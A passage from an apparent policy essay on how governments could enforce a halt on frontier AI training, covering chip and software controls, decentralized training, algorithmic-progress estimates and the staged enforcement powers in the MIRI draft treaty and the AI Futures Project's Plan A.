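Doctorow's argument is persuasive about songs and films, which any computer can copy in moments. Training a leading model is different because it takes so much calculation. The laptop described earlier would need three million years, so a government doesn't need spyware to stop its owner. The argument becomes stronger as training gets cheaper. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card will eventually be enough, a government could stop people from training AI at home only by controlling which programs they ran, and Doctorow fairly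 describes what that would involve.

### Approved software and remote attestation

The strictest option is a computer that runs only signed software. An approved authority attaches a digital signature to each program, and the computer won't run anything without one. Game consoles and most iPhones already work roughly this way. The authority has to know what every program does, including every new version, though it doesn't need to know anything about the person using the computer. Web browsers, spreadsheets and the Python programming language also carry out instructions that arrive after the signature check, so the authority would have to restrict them or inspect whatever people put into them. Students and scientists write new code every day, and they would no longer have general-purpose computers if they had to submit it for approval. Exempting their code would leave the signatures offering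 little protection.

Remote attestation lets a computer give an outsider cryptographic proof of which software it is running. A security chip records a digital fingerprint of each program as it starts and signs the record with a secret key that the owner cannot read. The outsider then compares the fingerprints with those of approved programs. Some game companies use a version of this against cheating, and some banking apps refuse to run on phones that fail the check. An authority looking for AI would have to keep checking which software is on each machine, and would still learn only the programs' identities. A computer running Python would give the same report whether its owner was doing homework or training a model.

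Both methods suit a data centre much better than a home. A data centre has a known operator that can agree to inspections, and engineers are working on checks that would protect its commercial secrets. At home, the same methods would let an authority refuse any program people wanted to run, including for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Chips that slow down for some work

A manufacturer can also make a chip slow at certain calculations. One way is to leave out circuits, which requires no knowledge of the user. Nvidia's gaming cards, for example, have very few circuits for high-precision arithmetic, so the many scientists who need it buy more expensive chips. The other way is to have the card detect a forbidden kind of work and slow down.

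Nvidia tried to block one use of its graphics cards in February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many that gamers could hardly find one. Its new RTX 3060 card was designed to detect the calculations for mining Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, and cut their speed by about half. Games ran normally. Within a month, Nvidia accidentally released a version of the card's control software that removed the limit. The company put the limiter on more cards that May, but cards stayed scarce and expensive for the rest of the year. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

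The limiter did impede miners for a while, and a halt would have the support of laws and inspectors, which Nvidia lacked. But Ethereum mining was an unusually easy target because every miner had to perform the same published calculation or the network would reject the result. AI developers can arrange their calculations in many ways, so a detector built for current methods could miss new ones. Nvidia also had no interest in stopping the mining of other currencies, and the limited cards could still mine some of them at full speed.

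### Limits on linking chips

Limiting the connections between chips is more promising because a frontier training run depends on those connections. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips whose hardware lets them connect only to other chips on a set list, which would cap the size of any cluster. An authority would need to know which chips were wired together, but not what they were calculating. Most households would never notice the limit, but film studios, universities and weather services, which also link many chips, would need permission.

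The same proposal includes two features that reveal more about the chip's owner. With metering, the authority licenses a set amount of training or inference and the chip stops when the owner has used it up, so the authority learns how much each owner computes. Geolocation lets a chip determine where it is and can shut it off outside permitted locations.

The United States has already tried a weak limit on the speed of links between chips. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with very fast links. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 whose links to other chips were less than half as fast. DeepSeek designed its software to work with the slower links and trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By then the United States had dropped link speed from the rule and was judging chips mainly by their computing power.

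That failure is weak evidence about whether stricter limits would work, because the H800's links were still more than a thousand times faster than an ordinary home network. Developers have found it far harder to train across widely separated machines. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of that kind has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, even with AI chips.

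### Printers that refuse to make guns

American states are attempting something similar with 3D printers, which build objects from digital designs and can make working gun parts. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that New York enacted the first such law in May 2026. The intended software would compare every design with a digital library of firearm parts and reject any that looked too similar.

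The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans the sale of any printer without "blocking technology". A companion section, the Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines that technology as a system that prevents printing until an algorithm has evaluated the file. Its definition of a printer also includes machines that cut shapes out of solid material. The state may build the library partly from scans of seized guns. However, a working group of experts must first recommend standards, and if it finds blocking technology infeasible, the state need not issue any rules until the group changes its mind. The requirement will take effect in 2029 at the earliest.

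California followed in September. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) lists the state's printer law, AB 2047, among ten gun measures that Newsom signed on the 26th. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the sales ban depends on ASTM International, a private standards body. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's justice department must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard showing that the blocking is feasible. If it has, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

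People in the industry disagree about whether the filters can work. An employee of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, told the Associated Press (in an article carried by ABC News) that the technology was mature and ready. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, said his group supports the legislation but "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. A more aggressive filter would also block more innocent objects, according to the article. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, the trade journalist Kerry Stevenson (2026) argues that gun parts often have the same shapes as ordinary parts, that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard, and that the late change has "effectively neutered" the law. "Never" seems too strong, since ASTM might accept a filter that catches common designs and misses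 others. But neither state has shown that such a filter works, and both wrote their doubts into their laws.

Critics also object to the monitoring. *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (Mir, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes New York's mandate as surveillance and censorship built into every printer. An earlier California draft would also have made it an offence to disable the filter with intent to make guns, or to pass on a modified printer with a similar specified intent (California Senate, *AB 2047*). Legislators removed the offence before the final vote. The draft offence fits Doctorow's account of how one restriction creates demand for the next.

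An AI filter would have a harder task than a printer's filter, because it would have to work out what a program will do rather than examine a fixed shape. But anyone can print a gun part on a machine that costs a few hundred dollars, while a frontier training run needs a large cluster that is difficult to hide. For now, inspectors enforcing a halt can look for these clusters and leave individual programs alone, an option that the printer laws lack.

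### Redesigned consumer chips

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would leave today's laptops and phones alone. As Scott Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which even a government could not do secretly.

The plan becomes more demanding if production of consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice its current level. Alexander expects this in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, or sooner if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Governments might then introduce cap-and-trade, limiting total sales and letting companies buy and sell shares of the limit. They might also have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI. If governments did both, companies could sell unlimited redesigned chips,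 and only the old kind would count toward the limit. Alexander does not describe how a redesigned chip would work.

Many of his readers thought this couldn't be done, because graphics and AI rely on the same arithmetic, so a chip that was bad at one would be bad at the other. The only alternative they could see was a chip that monitored its owner's work and blocked whatever wasn't allowed. One reader already avoided Nvidia's cards partly because of the restriction on mining. Some also expected manufacturers to design products just inside any legal limit, AI developers to switch to them, and regulators to tighten the limit until it covered almost everything.

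Defenders of the plan replied that a halt needs only a large difference in cost. One argued that a training run would cost about ten times as much if developers had to use graphics cards instead of AI chips. The law also does not need a natural boundary. For example, American food regulators permit an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but object to four.

The defenders are right about boundaries, but the existing gap between consumer hardware and AI chips is smaller than this exchange suggests. The speed given earlier for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, leaves out its special matrix circuits. With them, the card reaches about 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the kind of calculation most common in training, roughly a sixth of an H100's speed. Nvidia already holds the card back, since a professional card with the same chip design does this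 work about twice as fast. One supporter of a halt who has worked on defining AI chips doubts that the best consumer cards are even ten times worse than an H100, and roughly estimates that most laptops are between 3 and 300 times worse.

Gaming cards lag further behind in memory and connections than in arithmetic. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for the standard H100, and it lacks the fast direct link between cards that Nvidia included in some earlier gaming models. Restricting memory and links would therefore probably work better than interfering with the arithmetic. A card with little memory and slow links could still render games well, and it would not need to monitor its owner's activity. The restrictions would hurt people who edit video, run scientific software or use AI models at home, all of whom want more memory.

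Better methods would erode such a handicap. If they halved the compute needed each year, as in the earlier illustration, a tenfold handicap would be gone in a little over three years and a thousandfold one in ten. A halt might slow that progress, but Plan A would turn to redesigned chips only once consumer hardware had become a threat, when a modest handicap would help least. Nobody has yet demonstrated a consumer chip that is a thousand times worse at training and still runs modern games well.

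### Why chips are harder to control than uranium

One specialist in the computing needs of AI, who helped advise the American government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to block only the dangerous uses of AI chips while preserving the privacy and freedom of nearly all other users. The specialist concluded that there probably wasn't one, and that the history of computing offered no real precedent for it. This was one person's search, and others may do better, but the conclusion carries some weight because the specialist wanted to succeed and still supports certain export controls and identity checks on buyers.

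The same specialist contrasts AI chips with uranium. Inspectors who track uranium can ignore how people use the electricity it produces, but an AI chip is itself the general-purpose product, so inspectors must look at the customer's work to know whether its use is permitted.

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor, usually to between 3 and 5 percent of the fissile isotope, or for a bomb, to about 90 percent. Inspectors distinguish the two uses by measuring how enriched the uranium is and how much of it there is. The nearest equivalents for AI are the number of chips in one place and the amount of training they do. Chips in a large data centre are easy enough to count. The training is harder to measure, because a chip keeps no record of its past calculations comparable to the enrichment level of a uranium sample unless its maker adds one. The comparison with uranium would fail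 if a few ordinary computers became enough for a dangerous project, because counting chips could no longer distinguish the project from a household with several gaming machines.

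## How soon would controls on data centres have to reach ordinary computers?

Inspectors enforcing a halt can leave homes alone as long as a dangerous training run takes more chips than a household or small firm could plausibly own. If algorithms keep improving at recent rates, four to six years from now one gaming computer could train a model that today takes 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of a frontier run. Six to ten years from now, one could train a model like today's best. A halt that also slowed research might stretch those periods to decades, and an unexpected discovery could cut them to almost nothing.

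### Where the world's computing power is

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That total covers chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The largest data centres, such as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana, each had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of the total.

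In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grew at that rate, it would reach about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and nearly 100 million a year later. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted almost exactly that in April 2025.

Consumer devices are far more numerous, but each is slow. Suppose the world has roughly 1.5 billion personal computers and 5 billion smartphones that each perform 10^12 FLOP per second, 200 million games consoles at 10^13, and 100 million gaming cards at 2 × 10^13. Together they could perform about 10^22 FLOP per second, compared with about 1.6 × 10^22 for the AI chips in Epoch AI's count. If these assumptions are roughly right, data centres already have more raw computing power than all the world's consumer devices, and their share is rising.

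We can also use this count to check Plan A's estimate that one frontier run would need 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. That share is several hundred million devices, which account for between 5 × 10^20 and 10^21 of the total 10^22 FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data centre achieves about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second in actual training. The devices would match it if poor connections and other waste took 40 percent of their speed at the low end of the range, or 70 percent at the high end. They would probably lose more, so Plan A's estimate looks reasonable and perhaps a little low.

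In the early years of a halt, AI chips that inspectors failed to find would matter much more than laptops. If inspectors missed one percent of 15.7 million H100-equivalents, 157,000 would remain, half as many as a leading data centre had at the end of 2025.

### Training over the internet

Developers can link computers in different places into a single training run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a workshop paper on the consequences for governance, distinguishes two ways of doing this. Large companies can link their own distant data centres, which inspectors could still find. Volunteers and small firms can also pool machines over the ordinary internet without central control, and rules for data centres might not cover these machines.

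The earlier figure of 0.1 percent of frontier scale for the largest such run comes from Epoch AI's December 2025 survey of these projects. One of the largest, INTELLECT-1, used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The largest used roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI compared these runs with the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, which took about a thousand times as much compute as the largest pooled run. A frontier model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would be a closer target, at less than 200 times the compute of that run.

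Slow connections are the main technical obstacle to training large models on home computers. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, and Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over such links by the simplest method would take 5,000 years. Researchers have found ways for the machines to work alone for longer and exchange much less data. One experiment cut communication 500-fold with a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of participants. If the trend held, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a run in one place.

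Pooled runs have nevertheless grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown about 5-fold. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is technically feasible but unlikely to happen this decade, because organisers would struggle to gather enough machines. For comparison, it cites Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that rate would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 but well short of that used in frontier runs.

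A treaty with a low ceiling on training compute would have to reach ordinary computers sooner. A network as fast as Folding@home would pass 10^24 FLOP in five days, or in a month if slow connections cut its speed by five-sixths. It would probably take longer than that, because training requires far more communication between machines than simulating proteins does. The network would also have to recruit a huge number of volunteers, and the police could see the recruitment too.

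### How fast the requirement falls

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary with the models and years studied. The 22,000-fold improvement that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found averages about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and other colleagues, gives the higher estimate of sixfold a year. It places models that took different tests on a single scale of capability, then estimates how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same level.

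A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly at such rates. In May 2025 Epoch AI counted xAI's Grok-3, released that February, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier, so a government that relied on the 10^26 threshold in the rescinded American order would have missed them.

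### A worked example

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lower ceiling. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The limits are cautious because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Several good open models already exceed the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

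A laptop running at 10^12 FLOP per second would take about 32,000 years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about five years if each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is 40 percent of its rated speed and fairly typical of real training. A gaming card that sustained 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second, about a quarter of what an RTX 4090 can reach with its matrix circuits, would take almost 800 years.

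Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for the same capability by g every year. After t years, the run takes 10^24/g^t FLOP. If g is 3, the requirement falls 2,187-fold in seven years, to about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, and the gaming card can finish the run in about 130 days. If g is 6, the requirement falls 1,296-fold in four years, and the card needs about 220 days.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for how long the wait would be:

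t = log(C / (s × T)) / log g

Here C is the compute the run needs today, s is the speed of the machine, and T is the longest run its owner would accept. The table shows the wait until one gaming card could complete a run within a year, assuming the card never gets faster.

| Compute the run needs today | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft treaty's ceiling) | 16 years | 10 years | 6 years | 4 years |
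| 10^26 FLOP (roughly today's frontier) | 28 years | 16 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 10^28 FLOP (a hundred times more) | 39 years | 23 years | 14 years | 9 years |

The rate of progress affects the answer much more than the size of the run. If progress is threefold a year, each hundredfold increase in the compute needed adds only about four years, whereas slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year nearly triples every figure. At MIRI's highest estimate of recent progress, 60-fold a year, the card would become able to repeat a frontier run in less than three years.

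### How the limit would have to shrink

To keep blocking whatever takes 10^24 FLOP today, regulators would have to lower the ceiling as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the ceiling would fall to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years. The ban would then start at a level where the draft treaty now only requires approval.

The largest cluster that people could own without supervision would have to shrink too. Suppose the limit starts at 16 H100s, with which an unsupervised owner would need five years to complete the forbidden run. To preserve that margin at threefold annual progress, regulators would have to cut the limit to about five H100s after one year, one H100 after two and a half, and a single gaming card after about four and a half. At sixfold annual progress, the limit would reach one H100 after eighteen months and one gaming card in less than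 three years. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter starting limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. That would double the initial margin to about ten years, but the limit would have to shrink just as fast.

However, regulators do not need to block every capability. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1, so searching homes to stop people from training an equally capable model would achieve little. If dangerous models would take 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods, a ceiling of 10^24 is 10,000 times lower. The ceiling could stay there for about eight years if training became three times more efficient each year, or about five years if it became six times more efficient, before dangerous runs fitted under it. A low initial ceiling therefore gives regulators time, but they would have to guess how much.

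### What would lengthen the period

A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress, since the rates above come from years of rapidly growing investment and computing budgets. Forethought's figures imply that between 2017 and 2025 methods improved about 3.5-fold a year for developers with growing budgets but only 1.9-fold a year for a developer limited to 10^18 FLOP. At 1.9-fold a year, it would be about 18 years before the gaming card could repeat a frontier run. But the smaller gain came almost entirely from one invention, the transformer, so under a halt there might be little progress for many years and then a large jump.

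Memory could add to the delay. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model with about 90 billion parameters, and the reduced run of 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP would produce one with about 2 billion. Standard training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the small model would need 31 gigabytes, while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. That shortfall is modest, but the example also assumes that a model with 2 billion parameters will one day match a present model with 90 billion. Small models have improved a great deal, but they have less room to store facts, so progress might well stall before they reach that level.

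### What would shorten it

A discovery that cut the compute needed a hundredfold would shorten every period in the threefold column by about four years. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* would worry more about such discoveries if the plan greatly increased the effort going into them. The plan might do that, because the AI Futures Project wants all AI research to be public and dozens of companies to catch up with the frontier.

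AI could also take over much of the research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean considered a cap on the share of computing power that AI companies use to make their models more capable. They estimated that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Both worked on Plan A, and they regard that year as time to put a more durable agreement in place. If they are right about how close such an explosion is, a halt beginning a few years from now would start with far better methods than today's, and much of the period in the table would already have passed. The draft treaty would also let people keep using existing AI, which could help them look for more efficient methods during the halt.

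Consumer chips will probably keep improving too. Alexander notes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the price of a given amount of chip speed falls about 30 percent a year. If gaming cards improved at that rate, the same money would buy about 1.4 times as much speed each year. If methods also became three times better each year, the six-year wait in the table would shrink to between four and five years.

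The worked example may also underestimate today's gaming cards, which it treats as ten times slower than H100s. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that data-centre GPUs were only about three times faster than consumer ones at training large models in 2025. If the gap is that small, every date in the threefold column would come about a year sooner. IAPS expects the gap to widen to about fivefold by 2035, but even a tenfold improvement in methods would more than offset that increase.

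### How the planners judge the period

Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades if necessary. They believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new methods could weaken it and that delay makes this more likely. They also expect a model trained at the ceiling to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time the treaty takes effect. They would let the parties change the thresholds and would prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence, so that the treaty does not depend on the ceiling alone.

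The AI Futures Project plans for a shorter period, with a deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040. It would restrict consumer hardware when production reached about twice the present level, a trigger based on the supply of devices and not on improvements in methods. If a frontier run takes 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices today, ten years of threefold annual improvement in methods would reduce that to between about 5,500 and 11,000 devices. Even at 1.5-fold a year, the run would need only about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the world's devices. Plan A would try to slow the discovery of better methods, and the companies it permits would by then have stronger models than a hidden project could train. But a government that watched only the production figures could miss when ordinary computers became sufficient for such a run.

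Other supporters of a slowdown are more optimistic. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's release of the plan, one contributor favours heavily restricting the supply of computing power while letting research on methods continue, and thinks this would often gain 15 to 30 years. The formula gives the same range if the period ends when one gaming card can repeat one of today's frontier training runs, and if methods improve between about 1.5-fold and twofold a year, which is plausible for researchers short of compute.

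Another supporter argues that total surveillance would not become necessary for a century or more, because governments could halt improvements in chips and algorithms long before laptops became dangerous. A critic replied that within 10 to 15 years people could probably train better models than today's on clusters too small to look like data centres. The gaming card would remain inadequate for a century only if methods improved by no more than about 12 percent a year and consumer chips did not improve at all. The supporter thinks that ending large industrial investment would probably be enough. But Barnett's catalogue of innovations, many of them developed with little computing power, suggests that governments would probably have to restrict small-scale research as well.

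## What powers would a halt need at each stage?

Governments could begin a halt with powers over a few chip factories and the owners of large data centres. To keep it going for decades, they would probably also need powers over researchers, because better methods would otherwise let small computers do work that now takes a data centre. Critics expect the next step to be control of ordinary computers and the people who use them. None of the main plans for a halt or slowdown goes that far, but each has some other drawback as a result.

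The table lists the powers roughly from least to most intrusive. A plan can skip a stage or adopt only part of one.

| Stage | What governments control | Whom they watch | Legal powers they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Factories and data centres | New AI chips and large training runs | Chip makers, data centre operators, AI companies | Licensing, inspection, the power to stop a machine |
| 2. Chips already sold | Every sizeable cluster of AI chips | Businesses, universities, resellers | Compulsory reporting, searches, forced relocation of property |
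| 3. Research | New methods for building AI | Researchers and the people who fund, teach or publish them | Secrecy rules, penalties for forbidden research |
| 4. Chip progress | The design and manufacture of better chips | Engineers and hardware companies | Bans on development, closure or purchase of factories |
| 5. Ordinary computers | What people run at home and at work | Nearly everyone | Monitoring without suspicion of wrongdoing |

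### Stage 1: chip factories and data centres

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and further training of any existing model at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not recall those models, but they could still prevent large improvements to them.

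A developer seeking approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show officials the code and training data, and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

Other rules would cover the machines. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared building that inspectors could enter. The owner could still use the chips for permitted work, such as running existing models. Inspectors could install cameras, measure the power supply and rerun some of the declared calculations to check that the operator had described them honestly. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Officials would also track each new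 AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and could cap the number made each year.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly because a cluster of that size would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. (The five-year estimate given earlier assumes slower, more precise arithmetic.) The limit applies to total computing power, so by the figures given earlier a household would need about a hundred RTX 4090 gaming cards to exceed it. But the definition of a cluster includes separate computers that people have "networked to perform workloads together". Read literally, even this first-stage limit would cover the home computers of a few hundred volunteers who linked their gaming machines over the internet, whatever they were calculating.

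An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and both countries would have to agree to its decisions. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its Director-General could immediately lower a training limit, reduce the permitted cluster size or widen the ban on research, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Acting this quickly may be necessary because AI methods can improve suddenly, but the power would also let one official decide, for a month at a time, what companies and researchers around the world may lawfully do.

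The inspections have good precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless federal inspectors are present. The US government can also take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest this power as a legal route for moving chips into monitored buildings. Giving a Chinese official a veto over an American company's training run is a bigger step than any of these.

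The AI Futures Project's Plan A would rely on similar inspections. After a temporary shutdown, the American and Chinese governments would set a shared ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chip factories, their customers and data centres would all have to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove which code they were running. Eventually, software in the chips would let either the American or the Chinese government stop the chips at any time. Until that technology was ready, cruder off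 switches would be used.

The MIRI draft also allows remote shutdown, but it gives that power to the Council, so both countries would have to agree. Under Plan A, either country could act alone, which would make cheating harder but also give each government a way to threaten the other's economy, especially once much of that economy depended on AI.

From 2030, Plan A would also stop large companies from producing new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nobody would search for the models people already had. Alexander thinks the loss might be small, since few companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion to train, but he accepts that the ban would be a real loss of freedom. To compensate, Plan A would make companies publish their methods so that many firms in several countries could build comparable models. He worries that a less idealistic government would adopt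 the ban without requiring companies to publish.

Alexander also argues that the United States already regulates AI chips in much this way, but his examples come from a January 2026 rule that is much narrower than his list suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies only to companies that want to export certain chips to China or Macau. It relaxed the previous policy of normally refusing such sales. Officials now judge each application separately if the chip is no more powerful than roughly Nvidia's H200 and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

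For each product, the total computing power shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The buyer must secure its building and screen its customers, and the exporter must name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

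These conditions resemble parts of Plan A, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected them to add only about a hundred licence applications a year. But the rule places no such conditions on chip sales between American companies. Alexander mentions only later, and in passing, that the rule was part of a plan to sell chips to China. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau statement that the controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is not the purpose of a halt.

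The legal basis is narrower too. The Bureau acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which let it issue the rule without public comment. That law covers exports and later transfers abroad, so the American government would need other authority, most likely a new law, to impose a halt at home. The rule is good evidence that officials can demand this sort of information from chip companies, but much weaker evidence that they could already run Plan A.

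### Stage 2: finding chips already sold

Rules for new chips would not cover the millions already in use. New chips may soon outnumber them, but the older ones could still be enough for a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues also reject a voluntary register, because the American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

Their plan starts with the largest clusters. On the first day, inspectors would begin monitoring every site with more computing power than 10,000 H100s. They would have ten days to reach sites above 1,000, a hundred days for those above 100, and two years for the rest, down to the limit of 16. They would not register single chips. The treaty's text is stricter and gives each country only 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. Two years seems more realistic, because Scher and colleagues admit that clusters below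 100 H100s may be quite difficult to find.

Large data centres are easy to spot from their size, heat and power lines. Inspectors might still have to visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre and a government could secretly convert one. Finding smaller clusters would take police work. Manufacturers and distributors would hand over several years of sales records, and officials would interview technicians, offer to buy chips, reward whistleblowers and run sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China.

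This search would affect far more people than the inspection of a few factories. According to MIRI's *Summary*, 16 H100s are about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Universities, start-ups, resellers and repair shops would have to account for their chips, and some owners would have to move theirs to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100 or its equivalent, so that they would notice anyone assembling a new cluster.

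Governments already have most of the powers a halt would need. Police can search a warehouse with a warrant, and tax inspectors can demand sales records. Using these powers on a whole class of computer equipment and sharing the results with a rival state would be new.

Plan A includes a similar search. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, many of them through customer records, and move them to licensed data centres that both can audit. The missing 1.5 percent could supply a secret project. A defender of the plan in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, even if a government had skilfully diverted chips in advance. The planners calculate that the project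 would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate is one reason for Plan A's deadline, but a much more efficient method would shorten that time.

For hardware, Plan A would normally stop here. Even its fallback for consumer devices, described earlier, would not involve monitoring their owners.

### Stage 3: restricting research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for them. First, methods steadily improve, which would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Second, progress sometimes jumps. They credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed, or about two years of ordinary progress at once, and a similar discovery during a halt might come with little warning. Third, researchers might make an entirely different approach work, probably with far less compute than today's methods.

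The draft treaty would therefore restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as methods for training it outside monitored buildings. Officials would classify each kind of restricted research as "controlled", which researchers could continue under supervision, or "banned", which would be illegal to conduct, fund, teach or publish. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised uses would remain legal. Anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident could report it securely.

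Scher and colleagues hope the ban can stay narrow outside AI but accept that it might be broad within it. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too wide and needs refining to clearly exclude harmless systems such as spellcheckers. Even then, the boundary would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a medical model might also improve a general one, and officials would have to judge the risk before anyone knew how far the method could go.

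To check compliance with the ban, the American and Chinese governments would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and would monitor where they worked. A researcher's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. The two countries would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could receive asylum, and contracts that forbade them to speak would be void. Each country would set its own penalties. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

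Whether this is practical depends on how many people count as specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If one interviewer could see 200 people a year (an illustrative figure), 350 interviewers could meet all 70,000 annually. But several million people, perhaps tens of millions, have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing 10 million of them a year would take 50,000 interviewers, so the ban remains manageable only if expertise stays rare.

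It would also be weakest against small projects, where a permanent halt would need it most. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on a different paradigm might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Legal penalties would still deter many researchers, because most want a lawful career, and funders and journals would reject such work.

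### Secrecy laws as precedents

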